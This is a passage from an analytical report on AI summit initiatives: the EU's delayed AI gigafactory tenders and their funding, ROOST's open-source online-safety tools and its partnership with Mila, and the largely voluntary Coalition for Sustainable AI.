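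The causes of the later delays are clearer. On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 because some member states still had to finish their national budget procedures and commit the money to match the EU's share. At the end of November it moved the Lot 2 deadline again, to 30 December 2026, to give bidders longer to prepare (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026)). Lot 2 has at least one serious bidder, a Spanish-backed consortium of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

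The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and construction to begin that year. Operators then have up to 18 months to open the gigafactories, so some may not open until the second half of 2028, more than three years after the summit. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, head of the London AI research firm Evident, told Communications of the ACM in 2025 that the plan was "highly bureaucratic" and too slow. The delays support her criticism, although some of the time was spent changing EU law and bringing 18 member states into a joint purchase.

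### Is the money new?

Open Future accuses the Commission of habitually announcing large sums and then assembling them from funds already committed. Warso cites a promise of €1 billion for AI uptake, which the Commission presented as a milestone in April 2026. In 2018 it had already set a goal of at least €1 billion a year for AI, largely from the same two programmes. In a breakdown of the Paris total for Tech Policy Press, Warso also traces the €50 billion to programmes that the EU had created long before the summit, probably with contributions from member states.

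The Commission said on the day of the announcement that the initial funding would come from existing programmes. It had little choice, because it cannot add to the EU's seven-year budget on its own. Warso accepts that moving money between purposes can matter, as when funds go from research to building and using AI. In Paris, von der Leyen also cited €10 billion for the smaller AI factories, shared between the EU and member states, and said "it is happening right now". The €4 billion for the second phase would be a new allocation if the next budget includes it. The stronger complaint is that the available record does not show whether most of the €50 billion is new or existing money.

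Outsiders have trouble checking the EU's AI spending because it has no common label. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors recommended introducing one across all EU programmes. The Commission refused, citing the cost and administrative burden and saying it considered its existing indicators good enough. The member states backed the Commission. This reasoning might be adequate for small grants spread over many programmes, but it is less convincing now that the Commission has put a single figure of €50 billion on the total.

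Private spending is even harder to track. EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* notes that checking the Champions' pledge means piecing together press releases. Commercial databases can help those who can afford them, but they define "AI company" differently. When Warso and Keseru searched two of them for European AI companies founded since 2020, one returned 8,036 and the other 13,361.

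An EU plan separate from InvestAI but with the same €50 billion price tag may add to the confusion. CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reported the plan in late November 2026.

### Who will use the gigafactories?

The public buyers will take only part of the computing time, and it is unclear who will want the rest. Open Future describes the tender as a bet that European companies, researchers and public bodies will come to need computing on this scale. If they prefer smaller models or rent capacity elsewhere, the operators will have expensive chips sitting idle. By building first, the EU also pushes European AI towards work that needs very large data centres.

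Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity". EuroHPC JU has tried to limit the risk by requiring bidders to show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent or contracts from future customers. The five years of public purchases also give them some guaranteed income. These safeguards are more persuasive than the 76 expressions of interest, which came from prospective builders and are little indication of who would pay to use the gigafactories.

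The gigafactories' most likely large customers are American. In its impact assessment for a planned law on cloud computing and AI, the Commission found that European data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts pay back the investment faster. EuroHPC JU allows such cloud companies to be anchor customers of the gigafactories and exempts the services they run there from many of its sovereignty rules. The initiative is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on these companies but may rely on them for income.

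The chips will be largely American too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders obtain hardware. El Derecho reports that the Commission presents the letters as part of the EU's recent trade deal with the United States. Bidders may propose European-designed chips when they judge the technology ready, but the tender does not require them.

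The Commission considers control of a facility more important than the origin of its parts. A company under EU control must lead each consortium, the site must be in the EU, and staff there must run its critical systems. Operators must also screen all users, including those who gain access through an American cloud company, and should have European software working within four years of opening. EuroHPC JU expects operators to start with a few large customers and then expand to European ones.

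These rules would give European authorities control over the buildings and over the computing time they buy. They offer less protection to a European business that rents computing capacity in a gigafactory from an American cloud company, because the cloud company can still be subject to American law. The promised shift to European customers is also hard to enforce, since bidders need only present a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" for it, and an operator with loans to repay will have good reason to keep its existing customers.

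## ROOST and the Coalition for Sustainable AI

Two of the summit's initiatives had little or no money compared with the French and European investment plans. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that makes free software for finding and acting on harmful content and conduct online, work known as trust and safety. The Coalition for Sustainable AI is a network of companies, governments and researchers that aims to limit AI's damage to the environment and use AI to protect it.

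### Why small services lack safety software

Any service that lets people upload text or pictures will eventually have to deal with spam, harassment and images of child abuse. Google and Meta have enough engineers to build their own software for this, but smaller services usually have to buy a commercial product or build something themselves. A commercial product can be withdrawn. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned content for other companies, and cut off Smyte's customers half an hour after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025). One of those customers, the chat service Discord, had to build its own tools from scratch.

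Juliet Shen, now ROOST's head of product, heard similar complaints from safety engineers across the industry. They kept rebuilding the same tools at each new employer because they had no reliable open-source software (code that anyone can use, inspect and change) to start from.

Shen, Camille François and Eli Sugarman developed ROOST at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. In *Launching ROOST*, François, the organisation's president, named four technology companies among the founding partners: Discord, Google, OpenAI and the gaming platform Roblox. The rest were mostly philanthropies, including the Knight Foundation and organisations linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Another partner was AI Collaborative, whose head, Martin Tisné, was also one of the summit's envoys. His dual role may help explain ROOST's prominent place in Paris.

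Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) put the funding at more than $27 million, while François put it at $28 million. The money was for ROOST's first four years, or about $7 million a year. ROOST started with tools against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and planned software to detect other harms and consoles where moderators could review posts.

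### From a flagged image to a report

Services detect CSAM in two main ways. The older method, hash matching, turns each uploaded image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. It cannot recognise new material, including AI-generated images. To detect new material, a service needs a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an image is to show abuse.

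The service then has to decide how high the estimate must be before it acts, which is difficult because abuse images are rare among ordinary uploads. Suppose that 10 in every million images show abuse, and that a classifier catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. For every million images, it would flag about 1,000 innocent ones along with the 9 that show abuse. In a laboratory test where half the images showed abuse, over 99% of its flags would be correct.

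Human reviewers have to check what the software finds. Coop, ROOST's review tool, queues flagged items and can blur them, show them in grey and mute videos to reduce the strain on reviewers. A reviewer decides whether to remove the item or take other action, and Coop records the decision. If the item is child sexual abuse material, Coop can send a report directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

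On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a CSAM classifier that works with Coop. It is free, but OpenAI must approve each user, and users need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes OpenAI's documentation as the first of its kind for a CSAM classifier. In the documentation, OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that it has not tested the classifier on video.

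### What ROOST has released, and who uses it

ROOST built its two main tools from software that other companies had developed. Discord donated Osprey, which checks activity on a service against rules that the service writes. A rule might flag new accounts that send the same link to hundreds of people. Bluesky, Discord and the messaging network Matrix use Osprey, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*. Juliet Shen reported in *Osprey 1.1.0* that the tool processes more than 50 million events a day. That figure shows Osprey can run on large services, but it is weak evidence of how much abuse the tool finds, because most of those events are presumably harmless.

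Coop began as Cove, a commercial moderation service whose technology ROOST bought in July 2025. Cove ran the software for its customers, so ROOST had to rebuild it so that organisations could run it themselves. ROOST released a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. Notion, a maker of workplace software, had used Cove and stayed with Coop, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Newsrooms, fan communities and chat apps also use it. An unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users estimated that running its own copy of Coop had cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%.

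The most detailed example is Kyodo, a small messaging platform. It pays $260 a month for the servers that run Coop, 60% less than the alternatives would cost, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026). That does not include the time of its six reviewers, who handled about 5,600 cases in one week. Kyodo filed 19 reports with NCMEC in under two weeks, and ROOST says the threats in them would otherwise have gone undetected. But Kyodo filed reports by hand before it adopted Coop, and ROOST gives no figure for that period. Kyodo might have found some of the 19 cases without Coop, but more slowly.

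The tools themselves also have gaps. Coop and Osprey still worked separately when Coop 1.0 came out, as ROOST's *Coop 1.0* acknowledged, so a reviewer's decision in Coop could not yet improve detection in Osprey. In December 2025, François had written in *ROOST in Review* that some of the most urgently needed open-source tools for child safety were still unavailable. Coop 1.0 and the OpenAI classifier fill part of that gap, although the classifier, while free, is available only to approved users.

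On 9 November 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry of open technology, which also includes Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. The alliance checks things like licensing, documentation and privacy, so a listing is not evidence that Coop catches more abuse. The next day, ROOST announced its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

ROOST also distributes other organisations' safety models through its Model Community. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content according to a policy the user writes. Roblox and Mistral have contributed models too.

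### The partnership with Mila

In May 2026, at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, ROOST signed a partnership with Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Mila (2026) said they would work together on research, datasets and tools, starting with harmful conversations between young people and chatbots. They hope to cover violent extremism and child sexual exploitation later.

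The first result came on 9 July 2026 with an early version of Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail, an open-source model that developers can add to a chatbot. It flags chatbot replies that could encourage suicide or that handle a young person's distress badly. General content filters can miss these replies, especially when users write in coded language.

The guardrail checks one reply at a time, so it may miss a danger that builds up over a long conversation. Mila plans tools that can assess whole conversations and what users write. Mila called the first version "not a finished answer" (Mila (2026)) and said it does not replace crisis support or human review. In the announcement, Mila did not name any chatbot company that had adopted the guardrail or report how often it is right. The partnership has produced a working tool quickly, but it is too early to say whether the tool protects anyone.

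### Can platforms pay for their own safety tools?

The argument for sharing these tools draws on the history of cybersecurity. In the 1980s most companies built their own security software, but in the 1990s many turned to free, shared programs. Anyone could read the code, including attackers, but this helped defenders find and fix weaknesses faster. Bluesky expects shared safety tools to help small services compete with large ones. ROOST adds that if governments tighten the rules and better tools aren't available, only established companies may be able to comply.

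The comparison is limited because a programmer can fix a security flaw once someone finds it, but a person who wants to evade an open classifier can download it and test altered images until one gets through. ROOST's design reduces this risk by letting each service keep its own rules and settings private, but it cannot remove the risk for models that anyone can download.

ROOST's funding raises a different problem because several of the companies that fund it have a commercial interest in how people judge online safety. OpenAI, for example, is a founding partner that supplies ROOST with models, and it makes the kind of chatbots that Mila's guardrail is meant to check. Kyodo's installation of Coop also sends content to an OpenAI moderation service, although ROOST says all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's own systems.

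François has stressed that ROOST is a nonprofit with philanthropic backers and "not a corporate membership organization". Coop's open code also gives users some protection, because they could keep using and improving it if a funder withdrew or ROOST closed. They would not have that protection if OpenAI withdrew its classifier. It is also unclear who will pay for maintenance after the first four years.

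Better tools also don't make a platform willing to moderate. Many platforms had laid off safety staff since 2023, and Meta had recently stopped using some of its automated systems for finding harassment and misinformation, as Platformer noted at the launch. Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among ROOST's partners, though Coop uses hash-matching software that Meta had made public. ROOST leaves each platform to write its own content rules, so a platform could install every ROOST tool and still remove very little. Kyodo's experience suggests that the tools help services that already want to moderate but lack the means, and ROOST believes there are many of these.

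### Joining the Coalition for Sustainable AI

France started the Coalition for Sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. Companies, associations and research institutes can become members. Governments and international organisations are supporters, whose role is to publicise the initiative and keep sustainable AI on the agenda of future summits. To join, an organisation endorses a "shared vision" and fills in an online form or sends an email. The Coalition then adds the organisation's logo to its website.

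The shared vision calls for standard methods of measuring AI's environmental impact and for companies to report the results. It also calls for analysis of a system's whole life cycle, from mining the metals in its chips to disposing of the hardware, and for research into algorithms that need less computation. It sets no targets or deadlines. Members do not have to measure anything, publish anything, or support the projects that the Coalition lists.

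Official counts of the Coalition for Sustainable AI's partners differ because organisations were still joining. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reported 91 partners on 11 February, including ten countries, although it quotes the minister as saying "more than 80 members". UNEP's version of the release, published six days later under the same title, reported over 100 partners and eleven countries. By spring 2026 the coalition had about 220 members, along with 23 countries and international organisations.

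The coalition's members include IBM, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, and the AI developers Mistral, Cohere and Baidu. Sustainable Tech Partner's *Coalition for Sustainable AI* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google Cloud were missing at the launch. In mid-2026, neither they nor Meta were among the roughly 140 members on the coalition's *Members & Supporters* page. Microsoft's position is ambiguous, because the Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* lists it among those that had expressed support.

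These absences weaken the Coalition's work on measurement. The largest cloud companies and model developers know how much electricity and water their systems use, while outsiders can only estimate it. But even if these companies had joined, the Coalition's easy membership terms would not have obliged them to share the figures.

### What the Coalition has produced

The Coalition is not a legal entity and does not ask its members for money. France, UNEP and ITU coordinate its work, but its 2026 presentation to new members does not list a budget or number of staff. Those three and the partners that run individual projects presumably cover its costs.

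Several results announced in Paris came from preparations for the summit, before the Coalition existed. They included a paper on the technical challenges by 36 scientists, companies and public bodies, and a competition in which more than 60 teams built energy-efficient models for environmental tasks. The International Energy Agency also launched its observatory on energy and AI, which remains its own project.

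The French minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, singled out a roadmap for standards, which more than 30 organisations had worked on, as a concrete result. Without common standards, one company can count only the electricity its chips use while another includes cooling and manufacturing, so their figures can't be compared. The roadmap sets out guidelines for assessing AI's environmental impact and areas where the main international standards bodies could cooperate, but it is not a standard. A year later, the Coalition for Sustainable AI still described the standardisation work as ongoing.

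The Coalition's clearest result from 2026 is the Resilient AI Challenge, which Bouverot had promised in Delhi. Teams received an existing AI model and had to compress it so that it needed less energy to run. The most efficient version that still met set accuracy thresholds won, with separate categories for models that work from text, audio and images. The consulting firm Wavestone (2026) won the text category and reported a 45% "resource optimization" with no loss of performance. The Coalition can take only part of the credit, since its *Terms Resilient AI Challenge* lists France, India and UNESCO as the organisers and the Coalition as one of several supporters.

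The Coalition also cites voluntary principles from the Delhi summit that encourage governments to favour efficient models and hardware when they buy AI. It planned to publish a follow-up guide for public buyers in the second half of 2026. Its online hub lists 25 initiatives for making AI greener and 41 for using AI to help the environment. A separate group of more than 30 members works to protect oceans and coasts, and a related programme for start-ups opened in January 2026.

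A project by one member, Resilio, comes closest to the measurements the shared vision calls for. Resilio aims to assess the environmental impact of large language models over their life cycle, using up to 16 indicators, in time for the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. As of spring 2026, only one company, the cloud provider Exoscale, had confirmed it would take part.

Much of the Coalition's remaining activity consists of meetings. In 2026 it advertised networking breakfasts, research presentations and side events at UN conferences. These may lead to useful work, but the Coalition's presentation includes no figures on members' energy use, water use or emissions, so readers cannot tell whether membership has changed what any company does.

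### A green coalition at a summit for data centres

The Coalition's aims are in tension with the rest of the summit. Its founding document warns that AI's current development may harm the environment overall, and that AI's footprint could grow exponentially. The day before the launch, Macron sought investment in gigawatt-scale data centres.

Some of the Coalition's founding members are also building this capacity, including Data4, Equinix and three backers of the Fouju campus: Mistral, Nvidia and Bpifrance. Their membership could be useful because builders can reduce a data centre's impact more easily than campaigners can, but they did not have to change their plans to join.

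The organisers saw the two aims as compatible. The Coalition for Sustainable AI encouraged governments to bring it large projects, especially "investment in greener AI infrastructure", and its shared vision treats environmental damage partly as an obstacle to using AI on a large scale. France could also offer data centres nuclear electricity, which causes far lower carbon emissions than electricity from gas or coal.

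This is a good argument if a data centre in France replaces one on a dirtier grid. It is weaker if the French data centre is built in addition to others, as Fouju may be for MGX, which also backs Stargate. Electricity used by a data centre also cannot replace fossil fuels in heating, transport or neighbouring countries. Low-carbon power does not address the water use, mining and electronic waste that the Coalition wants companies to count.

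The organisers' other argument is efficiency, which the shared vision and the Resilient AI Challenge both promote. If Wavestone's 45% means that each task needs 45% less energy, total consumption would still rise once people used the model for more than about 1.8 times as many tasks. The saving applies to running a model, not training it. At a site like Fouju, whose developers have planned around a fixed electricity supply, the operator would probably use more efficient models to sell more computing rather than to reduce power use.
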